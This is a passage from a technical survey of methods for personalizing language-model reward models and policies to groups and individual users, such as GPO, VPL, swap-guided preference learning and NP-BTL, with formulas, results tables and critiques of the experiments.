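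Supervised fine-tuning for each group did better than the prompts, while the per-group reward model did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have overfitted the small sample. That is plausible, since a rank-12 LoRA correction like theirs has about 98,000 trainable numbers for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and they had only 15 or 20 samples. But supervised fine-tuning trained similar corrections on the same samples, so overfitting of the correction alone can't explain the difference. The reward model also had to learn its scoring layer from scratch, whereas supervised fine-tuning could build on the model's existing ability to choose an answer.

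GPO avoids this problem because it doesn't train on the new group's data. On questions put to Nigerians, its score improved with fewer than ten context samples, while the two methods that fine-tuned for each group improved only slowly as the samples increased. In-context fine-tuning, the closest competing method, took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same type of graphics card, and the number of examples it can use depends on how much text fits into the prompt.

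Adding an embedded description of the group to each of GPO's tokens lowered its scores by one to two percentage points compared with using the group's answers alone. This is because GPO's small transformer is trained from scratch, with only a few such descriptions in its training data, whereas a language model has already learned something about groups such as Hindus or Republicans from its training text.

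### Shared questions and a missing baseline

GPO trained on more data than the per-group methods it was compared with. Every group answered the same survey questions, and GPO trained on the other groups' answers. When it predicted what a new group thought about climate change, it had already learned what up to 18 other groups thought about it. Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model had only the new group's 15 or 20 samples, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate how well each method uses those samples. In-context fine-tuning also learned from the other groups, so GPO's lead over that method is better evidence for its design.

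Zhao and colleagues didn't report a simple baseline that ignores the context set and predicts the training groups' average answer to each question. It would have shown how much the other groups' answers contribute. This baseline could do well even where groups disagree. Suppose the training groups' average on the climate question is 35%, 35%, 20% and 10%. As a prediction for the group with 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, that average scores 0.95. The 22 demographic groups also overlap, since the same person can be male, Protestant and Republican, which makes a new group more predictable from the old ones.

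GPO's scores for Nigeria rose with more context, so it can't have been predicting only an average. In an example about climate change, its predictions also shifted towards the right answer when the context came from Hindus. The experiments show that the module adapts, but not how much of its performance came from adapting and how much from what it had already learned about the questions.

Group Preference Optimization also differs from the earlier neural processes in having far fewer functions to train on. Nguyen and Grover could draw new random curves for every training step, while Zhao and colleagues had at most 18 US groups or 11 countries, and only about six countries in the smallest split. Randomly splitting each group's data into context and targets produces many training exercises, but no new kinds of group. It is unclear how well the module would do on a population unlike any in training,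 and the poor results of transformer neural processes on periodic curves are a reason for caution.

### Single respondents

Averages over many people hide much of the variation between them, so Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals. They drew 100 participants from each of 15 OpinionQA surveys on different topics, along with each participant's answers to 30 questions. For each person, the method received 12 answers as context and predicted the other 18. GPO trained on 40 people in each survey and made predictions for the remaining 60. Because a person picks only one answer, they measured accuracy, which is how often the answer with the highest predicted score was the one the person had given.

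GPO was more accurate than the prompts and in-context fine-tuning on all 15 topics. Zhao and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning and the reward model on only one survey, about guns, because both methods require training a separate model for each of around a thousand people. GPO did best on that survey too, but one survey is weak evidence about how it compares with per-person training.

This test is much closer to the task of adapting to a user from a few choices. An individual's answer to a question is a single selection, which may be partly due to chance and gives less information than percentages summarising the answers of a whole group. But all 30 questions in a survey were on the same topic, and the training data included 40 other people's answers to each one. The only fixed baseline was random guessing, and the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer would again have been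 informative.

### Federated training

GPO's training normally requires the answers of all groups in one place. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) removes this requirement with federated learning. Each group trains a copy of the module on its own data and sends only the weights to a server. The server averages them, counting groups with more data more heavily, and sends the result back for the next round. The answers never leave the group, although Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can sometimes infer private information from shared weights.

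On survey data of the same kind, the federated module's mean score on new groups was about 4% higher than a centrally trained module's. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds instead of 1,180 epochs (passes over the training groups). These units aren't comparable, because each round contained six local epochs. By round 634 each group had done about 3,800 epochs of training, more than three times as many as in central training. The extra training might also explain the higher score. The experiment supports the claim that separately trained copies of the module can be averaged without losing accuracy.

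The paper reports that the method treated groups about equally, with a fairness index close to 1. The index is 1/(1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. Two groups with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would have an index of 0.985, so the index can be close to 1 even when the gap between groups is considerable.

Neither PluralLLM nor the original GPO study used the predictor in a full RLHF loop, as *APPA* (2026) points out. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) did in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, with Google's small Gemma-2B as the policy. The policy read a survey question and wrote a score for each answer. Each country's predictor rewarded the policy for scores close to its own predictions, and the server combined the rewards. This shows that the predictor can serve as a reward in reinforcement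 learning. But the alignment scores also compared the policy with the predictions instead of the survey results, so they would not reveal a predictor's errors. The training also produced a single policy for all countries, rather than one that adapts to each.

### From predicting opinions to judging responses

All these experiments used multiple-choice questions. In the original study, the module predicted how people would answer, and no language model wrote responses to suit a group. Zhao and colleagues chose surveys because they are easy to score. They leave longer responses to future work, along with the possible harm from matching a group's harmful preferences. A module that predicts opinions on gun laws well may still predict poorly which of two essays a person would rather read.

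Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested Group Preference Optimization on real choices between written responses. They used 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, and 723 from PRISM. The median user had made seven choices in Arena and 22 in PRISM. The last 30% of each user's choices were the target set. To make the test harder, the researchers removed choices on which five language models all agreed and prompts on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree.

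They changed GPO's input to a single embedding of the conversation and both responses, and its output to a prediction of which response the user preferred. The table gives its accuracy with embeddings from three sizes of Llama model, where chance is 50%. It also gives the accuracy of the same language models when asked directly which response is better, and of an ordinary BTL reward model with no information about the user.

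| Dataset and model size | Language model asked directly | GPO | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3 billion | 54.2% | 53.9% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | 53.7% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | 56.7% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| PRISM, 3 billion | 51.7% | 55.3% | 61.7% |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 52.8% | 56.5% | 64.3% |
| PRISM, 70 billion | 54.4% | 55.7% | 63.5% |

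On Chatbot Arena, GPO's 95% confidence intervals extend about 4 points either way, so its small advantages over the language models could be due to chance. On PRISM, where the intervals extend about 1.2 points, the gains with the two smaller models look real. The ordinary reward model was 6 to 15 points more accurate than GPO in every comparison.

That last comparison is lopsided. The ordinary reward model trained on about 23,000 choices from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM, including many that the filters had removed from the test. GPO trained on 23 users from Arena and 280 from PRISM. The result shows that a large amount of general preference data was more useful than a few personal choices processed by this module. It doesn't show that users' own choices are useless.

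The conditions that helped GPO on surveys were also missing. Nobody else in the training data had judged the same pair of responses, so the module couldn't start from other people's opinions of them. Each context point was one person's choice between two texts, which can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, and nothing indicated which difference mattered.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracies for GPO, from 58.8% to 67.6% on three topics, but these figures don't measure adaptation. Their data contain only one question per user, so they ran the module without any context choices.

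The adapted version has another weakness because it embeds both responses together. The survey version gives each answer its own score, but the adapted module outputs only a preference between the two responses, and nothing in its design ensures that it picks the same response when their order is swapped. Its preferences could also be circular, with response A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. A BTL reward model rules out both inconsistencies because it scores each response separately and compares the scores.

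## Inferring a distribution over users, 2024 to 2026: variational reward models

A BTL reward model can adapt to different users and still rank responses consistently if it takes a description of the user as a second input. In August 2024 Poddar and colleagues built such a model and called the method Variational Preference Learning (VPL). An encoder compresses the user's context set into a vector *z*, the user embedding. The probability that this user prefers response A to response B is then

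$$P(s_A \succ s_B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(s_A,z) - r(s_B,z)\big)$$

where *s* stands for a prompt and a response together. For any fixed *z* this is an ordinary BTL model, and a different *z* can give a different ranking.

### From a few choices to a user embedding

In the language experiments, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into the embedding of its last token.
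2. A small network takes the two embeddings from one choice and outputs a code for that choice.
3. An attention layer combines the codes of all the context choices into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution over *z*.
4. The model draws a *z* from this distribution and joins it to the embedding of a new response, and a second small network outputs the reward.

Training maximises

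$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid C)}\big[\log P(\text{target choice}\mid z)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *C* is the context set, *q* is the encoder's distribution, and κ is the weight of the second term. With κ = 1 this is an evidence lower bound, like the one for the latent neural process. Poddar and colleagues also paired each target choice with four or eight different context sets from the same user, which they found essential on larger datasets. Neural processes likewise train on many random splits of each function's points.

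VPL differs from a latent neural process mainly in its KL term. A latent neural process compares the encoder's distribution given both context and targets with its distribution given the context alone, so information about the function that comes from the context doesn't add to the penalty. VPL compares the encoder's distribution with a prior *p*(*z*) that is the same for every user, so any information about the user in *z* increases the penalty.

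At full weight (κ = 1), the KL penalty can cancel the benefit of personalisation. Suppose two kinds of user are equally common and disagree on every pair. Knowing a user's kind can improve the log-probability of a target choice by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, the difference between a coin flip and certainty. But a *z* that identifies the kind adds at least 0.69 nats to the KL term on average, so with one target choice per context set, the model gains nothing by using *z*. The same holds for any other mixture of users, because *z* cannot contain more information about the target than about the context set that produced it.

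Predicting several targets from each *z* or using a smaller κ would change this balance. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues used one target per context set. They list κ as 0.0001 for one dataset and 0.0 for the other, on which they obtained their main language results. When κ is zero, nothing prevents the encoder from shrinking the spread of *z* until it outputs a single vector for each context set, which would make the model in effect a conditional neural process with an attention layer. Those results show that a reward model can learn to use a context set, but they provide little evidence about whether a distribution over users helps.

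### Simulated users from UltraFeedback

Poddar and colleagues could not find a large, realistic dataset of choices by people with diverse preferences, so they simulated users. They used UltraFeedback, a public 2023 dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user is a rule that always chooses the response with the higher score on one of these qualities.

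The first version of the dataset, UF-P-2, has one user who judges responses by helpfulness and one who judges them by honesty. The researchers removed every pair on which the two agreed or had no clear preference, which left about 4,000 pairs, all conflicting. UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four qualities. The researchers removed only the pairs on which all four agreed, along with each user's ties, so a choice may still fail to distinguish one user from another. About 7,500 pairs per user remained.

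The context sets came from a fixed "survey" of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The model received eight of a user's answers for UF-P-2, and between two and eight for UF-P-4. This setup makes users easy to identify. In UF-P-2, every survey question separates the two kinds of user, and the simulated users never make mistakes, so a single answer is enough to tell which kind a user is. With only 16 fixed questions, the encoder can also memorise what each answer implies without learning to interpret choices between unfamiliar texts.

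A simpler dataset, Pets, contains sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Both kinds of user like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree about dogs and cats. Every context choice compares a dog with a cat.

| Dataset and language model | Ordinary BTL | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.92% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Pets, conflicting pairs only, GPT-2 | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
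| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |
| UF-P-2, Llama2-7B (one run) | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |

The BTL model's accuracy on UF-P-2 is close to the 50% that the ceiling formula gives for a conflict rate of 1. Distributional preference learning, which also has no information about the user, does no better. On Pets, some of the accuracies for these two methods are higher than a single ranking could achieve if the two kinds of user were equally common. Poddar and colleagues explain that the datasets were imbalanced, so a model could score higher by predicting the majority's choices.

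VPL's remaining errors on UF-P-2 probably have little to do with identifying the user. In a separate test with only the honesty user from UF-P-4, the BTL model picked the higher-scored response 77.04% of the time and VPL 77.16%. With two kinds of user, VPL reached 75–76%, close to its single-user accuracy. With four kinds it fell well short, although the other three users may be harder to predict than the honesty user.

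Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the answers in the context sets after training. With 25% of the answers flipped, VPL still did better than the other methods, and longer context sets made it more accurate. With 50% flipped, the answers contain no information, and VPL matched the BTL model. A majority vote shows why longer context sets help. If each answer points to the wrong kind of user with probability 1/4, a vote over two answers (with ties broken at random) identifies the right kind 75% of the time, while a vote over eight does so 93% of the time. Real users may be harder because their choices can differ from those of a simple type systematically as well as by accident.

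### Putting every user's rewards on one scale

Training a policy on these rewards is also difficult because a consistent user's choices barely determine the scale of the rewards. Choices depend only on differences between rewards. A difference of 10 already gives the preferred response a 99.995% probability of being chosen, so a difference of 100 fits the data about equally well. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of *z* produced rewards on vastly different scales. If one policy is trained on all of them, the users with the largest rewards can dominate what it learns.

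Win probabilities don't have this problem, because they always lie between 0 and 1. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with the average probability that the user prefers *s*<sub>A</sub> to other options in the data:

$$\tilde r(s_A,z) = \mathbb{E}_{s_B}\big[P(s_A\succ s_B\mid z)\big]$$

This is the Borda count again, but for one user's preferences instead of a population's. Suppose one user's rewards for three responses are 3, 1 and 0, and another's are 30, 10 and 0. Each response's new reward is the probability that the user prefers it to another response, averaged over the other two. The new rewards are 0.92, 0.43 and 0.16 for the first user and 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00 for the second. The range of the second user's rewards was ten times that of the first user's, and is now about 1.3 times as large. The drawback is that a response's reward now depends on which other responses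 are in the comparison set.

Poddar and colleagues tested this only in simulated control tasks, the only setting where they trained policies. In a maze, an agent had to reach the user's preferred goal. In other tasks, a robot arm placed a box on a table, or a household robot put away a bowl or tidied a kitchen. For each recorded trajectory, the procedure drew a *z* from the prior and calculated the rewards for that *z*. It then trained a policy that took *z* as an input. For a new user, the encoder inferred *z* from the user's choices.

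The resulting policies did better than those trained on a single reward function, which often settled on one goal for everybody. In the maze, win probabilities worked better than raw rewards or rewards divided by their maximum. For language, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a language model to write responses for different users.

### When the reward model ignores the user

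VPL performed much worse when other researchers tried it on larger datasets. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested it with two Llama 3 models and found that it often suffered from posterior collapse. When this happens, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution whatever choices it receives, and the reward network ignores *z*, so all users get the same reward function. Nguyen and Grover had warned of this problem in latent neural processes.

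Kim and Kim confirmed the diagnosis by replacing *z* with random noise from the prior, which barely changed the predicted probabilities. They also counted "active units", the dimensions of *z* whose mean varies noticeably from one context set to another, and found none in the collapsed models.

They suggest two causes of the collapse. Long, varied texts and noisy choices are hard to compress, so *z* is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns to ignore it. The network also receives the full prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without knowing the user. A large KL penalty doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the dataset with two kinds of user, VPL collapsed at a KL weight of 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> but not at a weight ten times larger.

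Their remedy starts from an invented user who makes the opposite choice every time. Swapping the chosen and rejected response in each context choice produces this user's context set. In a successful VPL run on Pets, Kim and Kim noticed that the swap reversed the sign of the encoder's mean μ and left its log-variance ℓ almost unchanged. In a collapsed run, the swap changed neither. They therefore added a loss that rewards the pattern of the successful run:

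$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore 0 if the original and swapped means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and 1 if both are (2, 1). An encoder whose mean ignores the choices gets a high loss even if the reward network predicts most choices well.

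The full method, swap-guided preference learning, has two more parts. One is a normalising flow, a series of invertible transformations that turns the Gaussian over *z* into a more complicated distribution. Each step multiplies *z* by a scale and adds a shift. Kim and Kim compare the encoder's outputs for the original and swapped choices. Half the difference between them, which changes sign under a swap, helps determine the shift, while half their sum, which stays the same, helps determine the scale. The other part uses *z* to rescale and shift the embedding of each response, whereas VPL joins the two vectors.

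The table gives accuracies for all three methods at the KL weight at which VPL was most stable, with the share of active units in brackets.

| Dataset and language model | Ordinary BTL | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of user, 3 billion | 62.25% | 62.37% (88%) | 63.28% (93%) |
| Two kinds of user, 8 billion | 62.59% | 62.66% (91%) | 63.71% (97%) |
| Four kinds of user, 3 billion | 57.07% | 57.03% (0%) | 61.56% (82%) |
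| Four kinds of user, 8 billion | 57.40% | 57.14% (0%) | 62.21% (96%) |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, although both papers call their datasets UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. Kim and Kim's version with two kinds of user has 55,636 training samples. A single reward function scores 62% on it, so it probably includes many pairs on which both kinds of user agree.

The new method was 4.5 to 5 percentage points more accurate than VPL with four kinds of user, but only about one point more accurate with two. With two kinds, around 90% of VPL's units were active, so it had not collapsed by Kim and Kim's measure, yet it was no more accurate than the BTL model. Active units show that *z* varies between context sets, but this variation may not improve predictions.

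The swap loss was not enough by itself. In tests with four kinds of user, adding it to VPL left the 8-billion-parameter model with no active units. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it activated 46% of the units but raised accuracy by only half a point. The flow contributed more. On the larger model, the flow and the rescaling reached 62.08% accuracy without the swap loss, almost as high as the full method. But the flow also uses the swapped choices, so this result doesn't show that swapping is unnecessary.

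The benefit shrank when the context set contained fewer choices. With two to four choices, the smaller model reached 58.12% on four kinds of user, against 56.94% for the BTL model. The advantage was 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 when the context set could contain up to eight choices.

### Using uncertainty about the user

Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Kim and Kim tested whether the spread of *z* was the right size, although the 2024 paper did use it in control tasks to select informative questions. Lee and colleagues made more use of this uncertainty in variational reward factorization. Factorization means that the reward is a weighted sum of *K* shared reward functions, usually eight or twelve:

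$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each φ<sub>k</sub> can reward a different style, such as a conversational or a structured one. All users share the same functions, and only the weights *w*<sub>u,k</sub>, which add up to 1, depend on the user. Earlier methods of this kind estimated each new user's weights by gradient descent, whereas Lee and colleagues infer them with an encoder.

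The encoder turns each context choice into its own Gaussian, with mean μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, and multiplies these Gaussians together:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

A choice with a smaller σ<sub>i</sub> gets more weight. For example, if one choice has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined mean is 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.2. Every extra choice lowers the variance, so the result depends on how many choices there are, unlike the plain average in a conditional neural process.

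σ<sub>u</sub> doesn't depend on whether the user's choices agree. Each σ<sub>i</sub> depends on one choice alone, and the formula for σ<sub>u</sub> doesn't contain the means. Two choices with means of 2 and −2 therefore leave as much uncertainty as two with the same mean, if the individual spreads are the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues present σ<sub>u</sub> as reflecting both scarce data and varied preferences, and they give an example of a user with varied preferences whose σ<sub>u</sub> is higher. Under their formula, any such difference must come from the spreads that the encoder assigned to the individual choices.

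Each shared reward function also has a Gaussian of its own. The closer the user's distribution is to that Gaussian in mean and standard deviation, the more weight the function gets. If the functions with substantial weight disagree about a pair of responses, the model makes a less confident prediction:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the weighted average of the functions' reward differences, and *v* is their weighted variance. Suppose two functions have equal weight, and one scores the first response 4 points above the second while the other scores them equally. Then *m* = 2 and *v* = 4, and the probability that the user prefers the first response is 78%, where the ordinary BTL formula would give 88%. The denominator is always positive, so the correction never changes which response ranks first. It can improve accuracy only through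 training, where it reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, whose preferences are each determined by a different mixture of ten reward models. PRISM and TL;DR record real people's preferences, which in TL;DR are between summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the accuracy for new users.

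| Dataset | Average context set | Ordinary BTL | VPL | Variational factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 choices | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR, larger training set | 50 choices | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 9.6 choices | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VPL was less accurate than the BTL model here and in the three other settings tested. This comparison and Kim and Kim's both come from researchers proposing a competing method, but together they are good reason to doubt that the large gains of 2024 extend to real users. Variational factorization beat the BTL model, but by only 1.4 to 2 points on real people's choices. On PRISM, replacing the corrected probability with the ordinary BTL formula during training lowered variational factorization's accuracy for new users from 61.6% to 58.1%, so how it handles uncertainty seems to matter.

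With a single context choice from PRISM, the method was still 1.9 points more accurate than the best competing method. One choice reveals little about a person, so some of this lead may come from better shared reward functions. Giving the model another user's choice as context would help separate this effect from adaptation to the user.

The researchers also had GPT-5 mini write eight responses to each prompt in different styles, and used each reward model to pick one. GPT-5.1, given the user's profile, preferred the responses picked by variational factorization more often than those picked by the other methods. This is some evidence that better predictions lead to better responses, although a language model judged them instead of the user.

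Lee and colleagues checked the calibration of the predicted probabilities using the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. On PRISM, the error fell from 0.084 for the BTL model to 0.027. It also fell on PersonalLLM and the smaller TL;DR set, but rose slightly on the larger TL;DR set, from 0.116 to 0.122.

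This test covers the final probability for a pair of responses. It doesn't show whether σ<sub>u</sub>, the estimated uncertainty about the user, is accurate. Lee and colleagues grouped users by σ<sub>u</sub> and found that their method had the highest accuracy in every group, but that only compares methods. A calibration test would compare σ<sub>u</sub> with how far the inferred preferences are from the user's actual ones.

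### A distribution over each preference

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do without a user embedding. Their reward model reads the context choices as text in its prompt. For each new response it outputs two numbers, a utility *u* and a confidence score *s*. For a pair of responses, these determine a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability *p* that the first response is preferred:

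$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\,(1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_1-u_2), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{softplus}(s_1)+\mathrm{softplus}(s_2)+1$$

The softplus function, log(1 + *e*<sup>s</sup>), keeps τ positive. The mean μ is the usual BTL probability, and a larger τ makes the distribution narrower. With μ = 0.8, the standard deviation of *p* is 0.12 when τ is 10 and 0.04 when τ is 100.

Training increases the expected log-probability of the recorded choice, with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform distribution over *p*. The weight of the penalty is λ/*N*, where *N* is the number of context choices, so it weakens as the context grows. Hong and colleagues proved that the loss for a single pair has a unique minimum at

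$$\tau^* = 2+\frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, μ\* is 0.917 for one context choice and 0.994 for 16. The ordinary BTL loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows.

Hong and colleagues trained on a general preference dataset without separate users and drew the context choices from it, assuming that the whole dataset follows one consistent standard. In tests on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, they drew the context choices from the same domain as the target, such as chat or mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one context choice to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary BTL reward model reached 70.2% without any context, so the new model needed dozens of choices to match it.

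It can, however, follow standards that a fixed reward model cannot. When the researchers reversed the labels in two safety datasets, so that the context favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model chose those responses up to 89% of the time. They also used it as a reward for training a language model, but only in mathematics and always with the same eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning. The trained model solved 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with a BTL reward and 50.4% with a reward for matching the correct answer.

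Hong and colleagues tested calibration by reversing a fraction *r* of the context choices and checking whether the model followed the reversed standard on the same fraction of new pairs. This test does not measure the model's stated confidence. The average discrepancy was 0.099 with eight context choices and 0.076 with 64. In a separate comparison with 32 choices, it was 0.10 for the full method and 0.25 without the KL penalty, so the penalty evidently made the model respond more gradually to mixed evidence.

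A well-calibrated model could still do badly on this test. If 30% of the context choices are reversed at random, the best estimate for every new pair may be a 70% chance that the original standard applies. A model that always picks the more probable response would follow the reversed standard on none of the pairs rather than 30%. Its average discrepancy over the eleven fractions in the test would be about 0.18, which is worse than that of the model Hong and colleagues trained.

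The training objective also gives little reason to trust τ as a measure of confidence. The minimum above assumes that a pair is always labelled the same way. If a share *q* of otherwise identical cases favours the first response, the best mean becomes (1 + *qN*/λ)/(2 + *N*/λ), but the best τ is still 2 + *N*/λ. A perfectly trained model would therefore output the same τ for a pair that divides people evenly as for one on which everybody agrees. A real network may not reach this optimum, and its τ could still be informative, but only a comparison with its actual errors would show that.

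## NP-BTL and NP-DPO, December 2024: adapting the reward model and the policy

The methods described so far predict which responses a user will prefer, but none of them trains a language model to write differently for different users. In December 2024, Kobalczyk and colleagues tried to do both. Their reward model, NP-BTL, is a conditional neural process that uses a user's context set to score responses for that user. Their policy, NP-DPO, uses the same kind of encoder to adjust a language model's internal calculations. They presented the work at a workshop on human feedback at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference.

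### A reward function for each user

NP-BTL assumes that every user has a reward function of their own, and that these functions are random draws from one stochastic process, much as a Gaussian process treats curves. A hidden variable *z*\* determines which function a user has. Given its value, the user chooses according to a BTL model with rewards *r*(*y*, *z*\*), as VPL also assumes, where *y* stands for a prompt and a response together. Nobody observes *z*\*, so the correct prediction from a context set *C* averages over all the values it might have:

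$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid C) = \int P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid z^*)\, p(z^* \mid C)\, dz^*$$

The distribution *p*(*z*\* | *C*) is unknown. VPL approximates it with a Gaussian, whereas NP-BTL computes a single vector *z* from the context set and bases the prediction on that alone:

$$z = h_2\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1(y_j^w, y_j^l)\Big), \qquad r(y \mid C) = g(y, z)$$

The network *h*<sub>1</sub> turns each of the *n* choices into a code, *h*<sub>2</sub> turns the average of these codes into the user embedding *z*, and the decoder *g* outputs the reward.

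Even with a single *z*, the model can reflect uncertainty about what kind of user the context set comes from. The decoder can give both responses similar rewards, so that the predicted probability is close to 50%. But similar rewards can also mean that the user hardly cares which response is chosen, and the output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The approximation can also have errors that more training would not fix. Suppose a context set leaves three kinds of user equally probable. One ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. The exact average then gives A a 2/3 probability of being preferred to B, B the same probability against C, and C the same against A. No single reward function can produce this cycle, and the best fit scores all three responses equally and predicts 50% for each pair. The problem disappears once the context set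 identifies the user, because the average then contains only one reward function.

For text, the appendix describes a slightly different encoder from the one in the equation. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A frozen copy of Llama-3-8B turns each response, together with its prompt, into the embedding of its last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. For each context choice, the model joins the two embeddings, with the chosen response first, and a linear map compresses them to 256 numbers.
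3. An attention layer lets the resulting codes influence one another.
4. The model adds up the attention outputs, and a small network turns the sum into *z*, which also has 256 numbers.
5. To score a new response, another small network compresses its embedding, the model joins the result to *z*, and a last network outputs the reward.

The main text averages the codes, while the appendix sums them. A sum preserves information about the number of choices, which an average loses. But if a user supplies more choices than any user in training, the sum can be larger than any the decoder has received. Twenty similar choices, for example, would give about twice the largest sum from ten. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't compare the two versions.

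### Training and cost

Algorithm 1 in the paper is the usual neural-process procedure, with users in place of functions. Each step picks a user at random, draws a context set *C* and a target set *T* from that user's choices, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(y^w,\, y^l)\in T} \log \sigma\big(r(y^w \mid C) - r(y^l \mid C)\big)$$

Unlike VPL, NP-BTL and NP-DPO have no KL term to penalise information about the user. Each context set also comes with 20 target choices instead of one, so an informative *z* improves many predictions. The size of the context set varies at random from zero to ten, and the model learns from the empty sets a default for users with no available choices. Following the convention for neural processes, Kobalczyk and colleagues included the context choices among the training targets, but they measured accuracy only on choices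 outside the context set.

In the text experiments, each update used 64 simulated users, and training ran for at most 450 updates. Going by the layer sizes in the appendix, the encoder and decoder together have about 3.7 million trainable parameters. The roughly 8 billion parameters of Llama-3-8B stay fixed, so its embeddings need to be computed only once.

If one pass through the encoder costs *f*<sub>enc</sub> per choice and one pass through the decoder costs *f*<sub>dec</sub>, training for *S* steps costs on the order of

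$$S\,\big(n_{\max} f_{\text{enc}} + n_T f_{\text{dec}}\big)$$

where *n*<sub>max</sub> is the largest context size and *n*<sub>T</sub> the number of targets. Scoring one response for a new user with *n* choices costs *n* *f*<sub>enc</sub> + *f*<sub>dec</sub>. One can store *z* and reuse it, so scoring 100 responses for a user with ten choices requires the encoder to process the ten choices once and the decoder to run 100 times. At 32 bits per number, *z* takes up one kilobyte.

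In practice, Llama-3-8B takes more compute than the small networks. It has to embed both responses in every context choice, which takes 20 passes for ten choices, plus one pass for each new response. The attention layer also compares the choices with one another. This adds computation proportional to *n*² that the formula leaves out, but it is negligible for ten choices.

### From the user embedding to the policy

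NP-DPO needs a way for *z* to influence what a language model writes. Kobalczyk and colleagues used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a technique from 2017 for answering questions about images. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with an attention block that outputs a vector for every token. FiLM rescales and shifts the numbers in these vectors. For the *m*th attention block, with output *o*<sub>m</sub>, the new output is

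$$o_m' = \gamma_m(z)\odot o_m + \delta_m(z)$$

The functions γ<sub>m</sub> and δ<sub>m</sub> are linear maps that turn *z* into a scale and a shift for each number in the output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. For example, scales of (1.5, 1, 0) and shifts of (0, 0.3, 1) turn the output (2, −1, 0.5) into (3, −0.7, 1). The first number grows, the second moves slightly, and a constant replaces the third. A user's scales and shifts stay the same for every token and every prompt until the context set changes.

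Scaling and shifting the output of each attention block by different amounts for each user is equivalent to giving them slightly different weights. The block ends by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix, so scaling the numbers in the result has the same effect as scaling the rows of the matrix, and the shift acts as an added bias. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore call the method parameter-space conditioning. The users' versions of the model can differ only in these scales and shifts.

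Training combines this with DPO:

1. Draw a user, a context set and a target set, and compute *z* from the context set as in NP-BTL.
2. Turn *z* into a scale and a shift for every attention block.
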